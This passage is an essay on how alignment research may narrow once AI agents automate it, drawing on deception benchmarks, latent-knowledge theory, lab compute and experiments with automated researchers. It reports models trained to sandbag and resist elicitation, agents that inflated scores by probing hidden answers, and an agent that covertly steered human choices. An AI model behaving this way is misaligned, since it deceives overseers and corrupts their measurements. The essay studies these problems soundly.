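# Diverse Agendas, Recorded Failures and Open Problems: Keeping Alignment Research from Narrowing Before It Is Automated

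## What could be locked in, and what are the proposed hedges?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, even when the systems are more capable than the people who oversee them. Until recently people did nearly all of this work, but AI systems now do a growing share. What these systems work on may depend on the papers, benchmarks, unfinished research programmes and problem statements that people leave them. If those reflect a mistaken or narrow idea of the problem, a large and fast AI workforce could spend its effort on the wrong research. Funding unconventional research, recording approaches that failed and stating open problems precisely might lower that risk.

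### Agendas and framings

An agenda is a programme of research with its own questions, methods and definition of success. Arb Research's 2025 review of technical AI safety catalogues dozens of them, most with a "theory of change", a short account of how the work would make AI safer. In one agenda, researchers try to delete dangerous knowledge from trained models. In another, overseers read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. A third aims to build systems that settle for "good enough", on the theory that a system that maximises a slightly wrong goal will do great damage.

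A research agenda rests on a framing, a set of assumptions about what the alignment problem is. These assumptions determine which questions and solutions look relevant, but researchers often leave them unstated. Two groups can both worry that an AI system will mislead people and still frame the problem differently.

On one framing, the danger is that a model states what it knows to be false. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for this. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives to a factual question when nothing pushes it to lie, provided that its answers to repeated and related questions agree. A lie is a statement that contradicts this belief and is meant to be believed. Each of the 1,500 test cases pairs a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, with a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it. The testers record what the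 model asserts under pressure, then ask about the fact neutrally three times. A language model converts the responses to values, and a program compares them. Among leading models of early 2025, the rate of lying ranged from about 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs but were not more honest.

Another framing of the danger is that people cannot tell what the model knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system chooses among sequences of actions, many of them too complicated for a person to follow, by predicting what the vault's camera would show after each one and picking one whose footage looks good to people. Some sequences look good only because they tamper with the camera or swap the diamond for a fake. To predict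 that footage correctly, the system must in some sense have registered the tampering, but the footage doesn't show it. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting the system to report such facts.

The obvious method is to train the system on questions about simple cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest in the hard ones. Christiano and colleagues described how this could fail by producing a "human simulator", which reports what a person watching the footage would believe, instead of a "direct translator", which reports what the system has worked out. Both give the same answers in the simple cases, so the training score cannot separate them. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved more generally that no training strategy that relies on feedback about behaviour alone is certain to produce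 an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem does not show that such training will fail in a given case, and it leaves open methods that also examine the inside of the system.

A human simulator could do well on MASK if it withstood the pressure to lie. The benchmark uses only facts whose truth people already know, and on those a human simulator answers as an honest system would. Researchers who worry about lying would therefore pass a system that exhibits the failure researchers who worry about hidden knowledge set out to prevent.

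How researchers frame the problem changes their daily work. Those who frame it as lying build larger test sets, lie detectors, and training methods that lower the measured rate of lying, while those who frame it as hidden knowledge first need a model that hides some. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to do this. They deliberately underperform when they judge that the overseer does not know the answer, comply otherwise, and resist attempts to draw the answer out. Arb Research lists lie detection and the extraction of latent knowledge as separate agendas, with separate theories of change.

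Neither framing is wrong, and MASK measures a failure that occurs in real models. But the field would be mistaken to treat a good score on a test of lying as proof that it had addressed the whole concern.

### Path dependence and lock-in

Economic historians call a process path-dependent when its outcome depends on earlier outcomes and not only on current conditions. *Path dependence*, an article on the economic-history site EH.net, notes that choices people made under temporary conditions can persist long after those conditions change.

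Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is a standard example of lock-in. Puffert's *Tracks across Continents, Paths through History* reports that early North American railways used six gauges extensively. A company building a new line had good reason to match its neighbours, because trains could then run from one network onto the other. Each line that matched gave the next builder a stronger reason to do the same. *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks* (Puffert, 2001) traces the regional standards of Britain, continental Europe, North America and Australia to chance events that this kind of feedback reinforced. Most railway engineers today would prefer a gauge somewhat broader than the common one, but the gain is small and the track has already been laid. Changes of gauge at national borders and inside India and Australia are still an expensive burden on commerce.

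Research is locked in when an early choice of framing keeps steering later work even though better choices exist. Path dependence alone is not a fault, since the early choice may have been a good one. Newcomers have reasons to adopt the common framing, much as new railways have reasons to match the gauge of existing track. They get datasets, code, earlier results to compare with, and reviewers who understand the question, which they would otherwise have to build or do without.

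### When lock-in does harm

Lock-in does serious harm only if the early framing is wrong or partial, later researchers inherit it, and nothing corrects it in time.

Whole fields have accepted wrong framings before. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light waves. In alignment, a partial framing is probably more likely than a wrong one, as when a field studies lying but neglects hidden knowledge. The field is also young. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* lists its shortage of experts and good examples among the obstacles to automating it. That shortage is also a reason not to assume that the field has already found the right questions.

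Whether later researchers inherit a framing increasingly depends on automated researchers, which are AI agents, or teams of agents, that propose ideas, run experiments and iterate with little human help. By late 2026, such agents had beaten human baselines on problems that a program can score. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) showed this for training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision, and *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) showed it for reducing measured faults such as deception and flattery. Conceptual work, which includes deciding what to aim for and how to measure it, has proved harder to automate. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) explains that this is because no verifiable signal shows what counts as progress.

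Choosing a framing is conceptual work, so for now people mostly do it and the agents work within the framing they are given. For instance, Chen and colleagues defined deception as stating something the model "privately knows to be false when pressured", which is close to MASK's definition. They gave latent knowledge as an example of a task too hard to supervise for this kind of study. That was sensible for an experiment that needed a score, but if researchers across the field chose framings this way, automated labour would go towards those that already have benchmarks.

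Some evidence suggests that agents rely on what they read. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the paper version of the same study, reports that for each fault the agents converged on one training method, "driven by the dominant literature". This finding is about methods, so it makes it plausible that agents would also inherit the literature's framings, but does not prove it. The literature is also an uneven sample of what people have thought. Arb Research tried to include early and hard-to-describe work in its review, but concedes that it mostly captured problems on which one can already write a paper. An automated researcher that learned the field from such sources would inherit the same gaps.

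The dispute about correction is the hardest to settle. Physicists abandoned the aether after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues point out that science has often recovered from poor judgement this way, by discarding ideas that fail tests and trying again, but they doubt that alignment can rely on it. If researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful system is safe, its developer may deploy it, and it may cause harm before anyone finds the mistake. More research by the same agents may not help much, because agents that share weights and training data will tend to share errors. Bowkis and colleagues also list steering a body of research, including judging whether it is broad enough, among the tasks at which human judgement is systematically flawed.

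Carlsmith is more hopeful, because much alignment research looks to him like ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Automated researchers could do a great deal of that work, including tests of better ways to evaluate the more conceptual research that remains. If he is right, the automation that spreads a bad framing could also help to expose it. This depends heavily on whether experiments with safe, weaker systems can reveal that a framing is mistaken before people rely on it for dangerous systems. The human simulator is a discouraging case, because it behaves well on exactly the questions that people know how to check. A test bed like the one Finke and colleagues built is meant to reveal such a failure early, and building it required someone to hold the less convenient framing.

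### Three hedges

A hedge here is work that people do now in case the leading framing is mistaken. As with insurance, most of that effort is lost if the framing turns out to be right. Researchers who develop an unfashionable theory or write up an old failure have less time to test and monitor the systems already in use.

Agenda diversity means keeping several agendas alive that rest on different framings. It hedges against missing options, because nobody can assign an agent to a direction that nobody has described, and an agent that learns the field from its literature may never come up with it. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that even a hopelessly incomplete agenda could point a future AI at a problem.

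A failure record is a written account of what researchers tried, how it failed, and how far the failure is thought to extend. Without one, later researchers may repeat the attempt, or avoid a whole direction because one version of it failed. Such records are scarce because, as Wen and colleagues note, researchers typically publish only what worked.

The remaining fault is an unclear target. A problem is crisp when it is stated precisely enough for others to recognise a proposed solution as right or wrong. Making a problem crisp can take years. Christiano and colleagues set out the problem of latent knowledge at length in 2021, but in 2026 Friedl and colleagues wrote that the field still lacked a precise formal framework for it. They offered one, built on diagrams of cause and effect that separate what developers can observe from what they cannot. Cotton-Barratt gives a reason to do such work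 soon. If automated experiments arrive well before automated conceptual research, it matters more that people have specified well what the experiments should measure.

Each of these measures could also backfire. An agenda may be unconventional because it is poor. A recorded failure can deter researchers from a direction that deserved another attempt. A precisely defined problem attracts effort whether or not it is the right problem. MASK, for example, is precisely defined, but the field would be narrower if it worked on nothing else.

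The test for each hedge is whether it would improve what automated researchers pursue. Let *p* be the chance that the leading framing is mistaken, and *c* the cost of the hedge. Let *u* be how much the hedge raises the chance that automated researchers, or the people who assign their work, take up a better direction, and *b* the benefit if they do. As a rough guide, the hedge is worth its cost when *p* × *u* × *b* is greater than *c*. A strong case that the field is on the wrong track raises *p* but not *u*. If agents never find the agenda, nobody assigns it, or they would have reached the same idea unaided, then *u* is close to zero and the money is wasted even if the framing was mistaken. If the hedge steers them towards something worse, *b* is negative.

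## How would work done now reach automated researchers, and who decides what they pursue?

In the rule of thumb above, *u* is how much a hedge improves the chance that a better direction gets taken up. It depends on how people's work reaches automated researchers and on who controls that process.

### Five routes

Training data reaches the most agents. A language model learns about alignment research from the papers, forum posts and code its developer trains it on, so anything published before the developer gathers that text may have some influence. All three hedges can influence agents this way, but only weakly. A little-known agenda makes up a tiny part of the text, and the agents that Chen and colleagues studied settled on whichever methods dominated the literature. Developers also choose what goes into the training data, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues,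 2026), a paper from the evaluation group Apollo Research, reports that AI agents now help to generate and filter it. A developer could also train a model to imitate one outstanding researcher, a possibility that Carlsmith discusses, and the choice of researcher would then largely determine the agenda.

An agent that can search the literature during a run can also read work that appeared after its training ended. Searching probably helps most with failure records, because an agent with an idea can check whether anyone has tried it while it can still change its plan. But the agent has to use the right search terms, and it may never find an account buried in an old comment thread. Unfamiliar agendas are harder to find this way, since an agent has little reason to search for a framing it has never seen.

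The assignment is a more direct route. Whoever starts a run tells the agent what to work on, in anything from a one-line theme to a long research plan, and experimenters have begun to test how much these starting instructions matter. This route suits unconventional agendas because one person can paste a neglected plan into a prompt without persuading a committee that it is good. The same prompt can include a list of known dead ends.

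The score that an agent tries to raise can steer it even when the assignment is vague. Carlsmith uses the phrase "number go up" for fields where the main test of a result is whether some crisp metric improved. Part of alignment research fits this description, such as lowering the rate at which a model flatters its users or cheats on tests. Crisp problems have the most effect here, because a sound measurement of a vague worry gives every later agent something to work on. Recorded failures can also steer agents if someone turns them into test cases. A test that exposed human simulators would lower the score of any training method that produced one, whether or not the agent had read about the problem. The risk is that agents learn to raise the number without solving the underlying problem.

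The amount of compute, or processing power, that its owner grants an agent limits how far the agent can pursue any direction. In an extreme example from Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI ran around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Funding for unconventional agendas can pay for runs, though hardly on that scale. A failure record or a well-stated problem can at most save some compute or help persuade the compute's owner that a run is worthwhile.

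### Nesov's argument

Nesov's *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, posted in April 2025, answers a common worry. If AI systems that can take over research are only a few years away, theoretical work that would take people decades seems pointless. Nesov's reply has roughly these steps, the first of them mostly implicit:

1. AI systems will be able to continue alignment research at a time when people can still direct them and the results can still help.
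2. What people can hand over to those systems is a mix of legible directions, meaning ones that they have described well enough to point an AI at.
3. Any research on a direction changes that mix.
4. The research need not be close to finished, because an incomplete agenda can still serve as a prompt.
5. Without such agendas, people would have to rely more completely on the AI's own judgement of what to pursue.
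6. The better people understand a direction, the better they can steer an AI along it, and the better they can choose where to steer.

Nesov concludes that people should make as much partial progress as they can before capable AI arrives, even on work that humans alone could not put to practical use for decades. This conclusion holds even if long timelines are unlikely. It applies mostly to decision theory and agent foundations, which study what it is to be an agent and to choose well. Methods for inspecting or containing today's models are more likely to be useful soon, so the case for working on them depends less on this argument.

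The argument depends heavily on the first step. One commenter, Kajus, pointed out that the whole idea depends on whether people can trust the AI that picks up the work. Another, Haiku, thought they could not, because the AI they would want as an assistant is itself misaligned. The fifth step also requires assuming that the human agenda is a better guide than the AI's judgement would have been. Charbel-Raphaël, who replied to the post, doubted this for current work on agent foundations and warned that seeding future systems with a flawed theory could entrench it. Charbel-Raphaël suggested leaving less guidance of higher quality instead, perhaps about methods and verification.

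Even if every step of the argument holds, it shows only that a written agenda gives people an option they would otherwise lack. Someone still has to take that option, and most of the comments under the post were about who would.

### The dispute over uptake

Nikola Jurkovic argued that agents will pursue a research direction only if AI company leaders, or agents those leaders defer to, choose it. If the leaders do not respect a long-term bet, their AI workforce probably won't work on it, and the human effort will have been wasted. Jurkovic therefore advised researchers to build credibility, develop a theory of change that many people accept, and put themselves in a position to supervise agents. Companies may want human experts as supervisors as long as agents are better at executing research than at managing it.

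This advice is somewhat at odds with the purpose of the hedge. Automated researchers would probably reach a widely accepted direction anyway, so recording it adds little. Company leaders are least likely to respect the directions that would add most. Jurkovic did allow that agents might see the value of an unpopular direction themselves and persuade the leaders to pursue it.

John Wentworth replied that lab leaders were the wrong people to worry about. He argued that no company had a lasting advantage or kept its most advanced models private for long. As long as one leading company kept selling access, outside researchers could prompt a nearly state-of-the-art model to work on their own agendas. They needed the skill to use AI researchers well.

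Lucas Teixeira objected that the companies have an advantage in compute. Once AI could automate research, they would use more of their compute for their own projects and sell less, and outside efforts could not keep up. Speed matters in this argument because a solution is useless if someone builds a catastrophic system first. Wentworth answered that at least five companies had plenty of compute and outsiders needed only one of them to sell access, and also doubted that a lack of compute would hold alignment research back.

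Thane Ruthenis thought the companies might all stop selling their best models for similar reasons. Once models are good enough at hacking, public access could bring lawsuits and political pressure. If a model could easily run a profitable business, its owner might earn more by keeping it. Or companies might sell only to large, vetted customers. Ruthenis added that once progress speeds up, a short lag can mean a large gap in capability. He suggested that a sympathetic organisation seek early access for a varied group of trusted alignment researchers.

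### Access and compute in 2026

So far, outsiders have kept access to strong models. Some of the best are open-weight, which means that anyone can download and run them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each one's lag from the day a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag for hacking and related skills. This access is also open to political challenge. Washington debated a ban on open weights over the summer but decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

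Mozilla's figures also help quantify Ruthenis's warning. If the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every *D* months, and open models are *L* months behind, then closed models can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long as open models can. Mozilla estimated *L* at about 4.4 months and *D* at 5.5, which gives a ratio of 1.74, a gap an outsider can tolerate. But if *D* fell to 1.1 months and *L* stayed the same, the ratio would be 16.

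These lags are counted from a model's public release, and the companies have better models that they have not released. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who described internal models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones and hard to contain in tests. People there were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Some favoured offering outsiders products for science, mathematics and business instead of access to the models themselves. Outsiders might not be able to use such products to pursue an unusual alignment agenda. Wentworth's claim that nobody keeps the cutting edge private for long has therefore weakened since 2025, although outsiders can still use models good enough for serious research.

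Teixeira's worry about compute is partly borne out. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the top developers together probably used less than half. But their share may grow much larger within a few years, and little of the rest belongs to alignment researchers. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic alone had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026.

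Policy could change who gets compute. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they use compute, with an independent audit, and move some of it away from making models more capable. In their illustrative example, the share of compute used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for safety and other non-capabilities research rises from 4% to 11%. This shift would help both outsiders who rent models and alignment teams inside the companies.

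Some agendas need more compute than others. Carlsmith observes that alignment experiments often need much less compute than capabilities experiments, but that this would change quickly if researchers had to compare different ways of training a model from scratch. Theoretical work may need little beyond a capable model and someone who can judge its output. Wentworth's route is therefore most open to agent foundations, which is Nesov's main example and which companies may be slow to adopt. Outsiders who produce a sound theory would still depend on the companies that build the most powerful systems to use it.

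### Carlsmith's plan

If companies put agents to work on alignment at scale, Carlsmith suggests aiming for an "alignment MVP" as a milestone, an idea taken from Jan Leike. This is AI that safely does all the cognitive work of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. MVP stands for "minimum viable product", the simplest version of something that does its job. Building an alignment MVP should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and Carlsmith thinks it is much easier. The MVP could then help build the superintelligence.

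At that point, agents could run the whole process while people still evaluated the work as it came out and stepped in only when they saw a problem. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" only for a later state, in which people no longer play a meaningful part in the safety or quality of the research.

The plan depends on a distinction between empirical and conceptual alignment research. In empirical work, researchers can test their claims with experiments, as when they train a model on insecure code and find that it misbehaves in unrelated ways. Conceptual work can't be tested this way before people have to rely on it, so they can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing. Carlsmith's examples include threat models, attempts to formalise agency, and the 2021 report on latent knowledge by Christiano and colleagues. The boundary moves, since better models have let researchers test some ideas that used to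 be purely theoretical.

Carlsmith would put special effort into automating the empirical part, then use that automation to run the tests of evaluation methods mentioned earlier. Agents could run many debates in which one AI argues for a true answer and another for a false one, to learn which rules lead a judge who doesn't know the answer to the truth. They could also train a model on easy problems and test whether it stays reliable on harder ones that people can still grade, which would give evidence about its reliability on problems nobody can grade.

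This order favours some hedges over others. Well-defined problems that come with a test fit the first stage, as do agendas that someone has turned into experiments. Most work on agent foundations would have to wait for the second. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building an alignment MVP requires no major conceptual advance, but grants that it might. If it does, people would need the theory before they had an AI that could finish it.

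Carlsmith also points out that human researchers disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so it is unclear whose standard "top human expert" refers to. A company that trains an automated researcher partly decides whose standard applies when it picks the experts and examples the system learns from.

### Who sets direction inside the companies

Pistillo and colleagues use "handoff" more broadly than Carlsmith does, to mean the gradual delegation of all AI research and development to agents, which ends when no human remains in the loop. They divide what is delegated into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. Decisions include "direction-setting", which covers choosing research questions and experiments to answer them. Public evidence suggests that handoff has progressed least here, and that people still set the higher-level directions.

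The paper also finds early signs of change. In one project described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, agents designed every experiment, and "direction-setting was the only meaningful role a human played". For a hedge, that is a large role, because a person who sets the direction can choose a neglected one. Pistillo and colleagues also cite Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026.

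The second figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. "Leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve, so an agent can lead without choosing what the research is about. Claude models also did the grading, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the measurements. Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

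Pistillo and colleagues report that the companies expect to complete handoff in 2027 or 2028. If agents do take over setting research directions, people will lose much of the assignment route, and hedges will depend more on what agents learned in training or find in the literature. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent in that position could approve safety experiments that waste resources, and that reviewers may find a bad choice of direction harder to spot than bad code. They want companies to report how much compute agents can allocate to experiments without human approval. That figure would also show how far an agent could pursue a neglected idea without approval.

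Keeping a person nominally in charge may not be enough. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had been covertly assigned to favour. A research manager who sees only the agent's shortlist could be in a similar position. Written agendas from other sources would at least give that manager something to compare the shortlist with.

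## What have experiments shown about steering automated alignment researchers?

People can give an automated researcher a seed direction, a research idea or theme to start from. Researchers at Anthropic tested seeds in two studies in 2026, with different results. In the first, a team whose agents each had a different vague direction kept exploring and scored higher than a team without seeds. In the second, detailed ideas from human researchers made no lasting difference.

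### Nine agents with vague directions

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues set agents to work on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small "teacher" model labels training examples, often wrongly, and a larger "student" model learns from those labels. The goal is a training method that makes the student as good as it would have been with correct labels. The problem stands in for a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

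The score is called performance gap recovered, or PGR. Let *w* be the teacher's accuracy, *c* the accuracy of a student trained on correct labels, and *s* the accuracy of a student trained with the method under test. Then

PGR = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*).

A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that the teacher's mistakes did not lower the student's performance. For example, the PGR is 0.75 when the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 75% and the ceiling is 80%.

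The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of combined agent time. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, a plain-language account of the study, puts the cost at about $18,000 for tokens and model training, or $22 per agent-hour. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, chose its own experiments, sent its predictions to a scoring server and posted its findings to a shared forum.

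Wen and colleagues gave each of these nine agents a different, deliberately vague starting direction. A second team of nine without distinct directions improved more slowly and finished with a lower score.

To see why, the researchers tracked how varied the agents' ideas were. They had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods, such as data filtering, ensembles of several models, and self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They then computed the Shannon entropy of the families in use at each moment:

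*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of agents working on family *i*. If nine agents work on nine different families, every share is 1/9 and the entropy is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. If seven agents work on one family and the other two each work on a family of their own, the entropy is 0.282 + 0.704, or about 0.99 bits. If all nine do the same thing, it is zero. Raising 2 to the power *H* turns the result back into a number of families: the first team is as varied as one spread evenly over nine families, and the second as varied as one spread evenly over two.

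The entropy of the undirected team fell quickly as its agents settled on a few families, mainly self-training. The directed team stayed spread out.

Keeping the directions vague may have helped. During development, Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and agents that worked from this pool did much worse. The pool leaned towards self-training. Many of its ideas also sounded principled but failed in practice, and agents that had committed to them wasted compute on them after the first bad results instead of switching to something else. These trials were informal, and the researchers did not repeat them at full scale.

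The main comparison also rests on less evidence than the number of agents suggests. Each condition had only one team, and agents in a team read one another's findings, so nine agents are not nine independent trials: one lucky discovery can raise the whole team's scores. The scores are probably somewhat inflated too. Agents could submit as often as they liked, and some trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Others worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score.

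When Wen and colleagues moved two of the agents' methods to new datasets, both worked on mathematics, but one failed on code. They also used Anthropic's production training system to try a method that had reached a PGR of 0.78 on Claude Sonnet 4, where it improved the result by only half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that they read the large model's preferences too crudely, by asking it only for a one-token choice between two replies. Still, they observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they were found on. The directed team's lead might not carry over to other settings either.

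### Human ideas as seeds

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues tested much more specific seeds, written by people. Their teams of five agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train ten faults out of small models, one at a time. The faults included sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth), power seeking, and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards.

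A method's score on each benchmark was how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. Its overall score was the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero if it left even one benchmark unimproved. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and a team could work for up to 48 hours.

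The seeds came from 28 researchers, each with at least a year in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the faults. They wrote 30 ideas covering seven of the faults and could spend up to eight hours on each. They earned $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour. The $4 covers only language model use, so it is not comparable with the $22 in the earlier study, which also covers training.

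Chen and colleagues started a new run from each human idea and compared these 30 runs with 30 others in which the agents chose their own direction. They instructed the agents to implement the human idea faithfully first, then improve it. The agents could bring in other ideas at any point, and could drop the original if another idea clearly did better after a fair trial. The two groups ended with similar scores. The number of runs given a human idea ranged from one for power seeking to seven for jailbreaks, so the pooled result is more reliable than the result for any single fault.

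A further experiment, which used jailbreaks, tested whether different seeds within one team would help, as they seemed to in April. It compared teams with no human idea, teams whose five agents shared one human idea, and teams with five different human ideas, with seven runs of each. The teams without human ideas finished highest on average, but the differences were within the margin of error.

The five different seeds widened the search at first. Chen and colleagues measured entropy over eight families of methods, using a moving window of eleven proposals. Teams with five seeds started at 1.9 bits, against 1.5 for teams with one shared seed. That advantage disappeared within about 20 proposals, and by the second half of the run all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits. This is roughly the entropy of a window in which ten of the eleven proposals belong to the same family.

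The seeds may have had little to add. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the test of general abilities and scored above zero as submitted, although the researchers had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing results. Agents could also arrive at something similar to a good human idea. For deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method had the same core, which was to train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. In the earlier rule of thumb, *u* was therefore close to zero for this seed.

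### The influence of the literature

The unseeded agents also had plenty of human ideas to draw on. Before each run, four "librarian" agents searched the literature and wrote up the methods they found in enough detail for another agent to reproduce them. Both seeded and unseeded agents read these write-ups. Chen and colleagues therefore caution that their comparison tests whether a person or the agent should choose the starting point, not whether human ideas help.

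*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* reports that agents that chose their own methods mostly chose the same ones, converging on the dominant literature. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. But the agents also responded to results on jailbreaks and on a fault called concealing uncertainty, where they began by having the model imitate good answers and switched to preference optimisation once it scored better.

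Agents sometimes had a good reason to favor the popular method. Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy run but allowed only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. The best score fell to 4.5% of the gap closed, from 26.4%. When they also let agents train the model to match the output probabilities of another version of itself, the best score rose to 18.7%, and 84% of the methods that passed the ability tests used the new option.

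It is less clear how much the agents gained from the survey. Chen and colleagues removed parts of the set-up one at a time, again on sycophancy, and compared the best scores after 150 methods:

| What the agents had | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Everything | 23.3% |
| Everything except the shared forum and leaderboard | 17.1% |
| A ready-made survey but no internet | 29.4% |
| No survey and no internet | 20.7% |

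The survey appeared to add nearly nine points and the forum about six, but each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the same condition differed by more than either amount. Agents without internet access also scored higher than agents that had every resource, which is another reason for caution. If surveys do raise scores, developers will have good reason to provide them, and agents will then start from whatever the literature already favours.

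Chen and colleagues found no correlation across the ten main runs between how broadly agents explored and how well they scored, so narrowing did not obviously hurt the scores. Teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run, which the researchers describe as its exploratory phase. However, most searches improve fastest early on, so the timing does not show that variety produced the gains.

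### Why the two studies may disagree

Chance could explain the difference, because Wen and colleagues compared only one directed team with one undirected team, and repeated runs in the August study varied a lot.

If the April result is real, the kind of seed may matter. A vague theme sends an agent to a different area and lets it find an idea that works there, while a detailed proposal takes up the agent's first few attempts and, if it scores badly, gives the agent a reason to abandon it. The informal trials with Claude's specific ideas fit this explanation, although those ideas came from a model and the August seeds came from people.

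The survey may also have served the same purpose as the vague directions in April, because a long list of published recipes already gives agents several places to start. Wen and colleagues' agents began with code for a few baseline methods, so a suggestion to look elsewhere could have been more useful to them.

The tasks and models differed as well. Sycophancy and jailbreaks have established remedies that an agent can adapt, while the best earlier method for weak-to-strong supervision recovered less than a quarter of the gap. The August agents also ran on a newer model, which may have needed less help.

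Finally, the August agents were allowed to drop their seed ideas and could see on a leaderboard which method was winning. This gave all five good reason to end up on the same method, even though they had started with different ideas.

Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so the right explanation is unclear, though it matters to anyone with an agenda to hand over. If the survey matters most, they should try to get the agenda into it. If the freedom to leave the agenda matters most, they should ask for a run that has to stay with it for longer, and accept that the compute may be wasted if the agenda is bad.

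### Filters and benchmarks

A rule that applies throughout a run can have a more lasting effect than a suggestion at the start. Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy and power-seeking runs with an AI judge that searched the web and rated how surprising each proposal was, given the existing literature. Agents could train a model only with proposals that scored above 60 out of 100.

Chen and colleagues report that the winning method's rating rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The ratings had to rise somewhat because the rule excluded everything rated below 60. The more informative result is that the agents' scores did not fall. The share of the gap that the agents closed rose from 23% to 34% for sycophancy and stayed at 41% for power seeking.

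The researchers then tested the same methods with Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model converses with another to provoke bad behaviour. The novel method for reducing power-seeking was much safer than the ordinary one. The novel method for reducing sycophancy was worse than the ordinary one and barely better than no training. One filtered run per fault is too little evidence to say whether novelty helps, but the results show that agents can find competitive methods outside their usual choices when a rule forces them to look.

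The choice of benchmark had a large effect too. One team of agents worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it reads, and was scored on a single benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but generalized poorly to two others that measure the same fault. It closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse by 11.9% on the other.

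### What the scores leave out

Both studies measured how far agents could raise a score that people had chosen, and neither tested whether a seed can help agents escape a mistaken framing. All the families that Wen and colleagues counted were ways of doing well at weak-to-strong supervision, so a team could reach the highest possible entropy without any agent examining whether a small model's errors resemble those of people overseeing a much more capable system.

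Chen and colleagues' unseeded agents also had a lot of guidance. Their briefing defined the fault, named the benchmarks and gave a one-line hint for improving on each. People had set the target, as in the early stage of automation that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Neither experiment included problems that are hard to supervise.

The failure of human seeds in August is therefore weak evidence against handing over an unconventional agenda. Those seeds were alternative ways to reach a fixed target, while an unconventional agenda may be valuable mainly because it proposes a different one. An agent would have gained nothing by working out that its benchmark measured the wrong thing.

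### New methods for old questions

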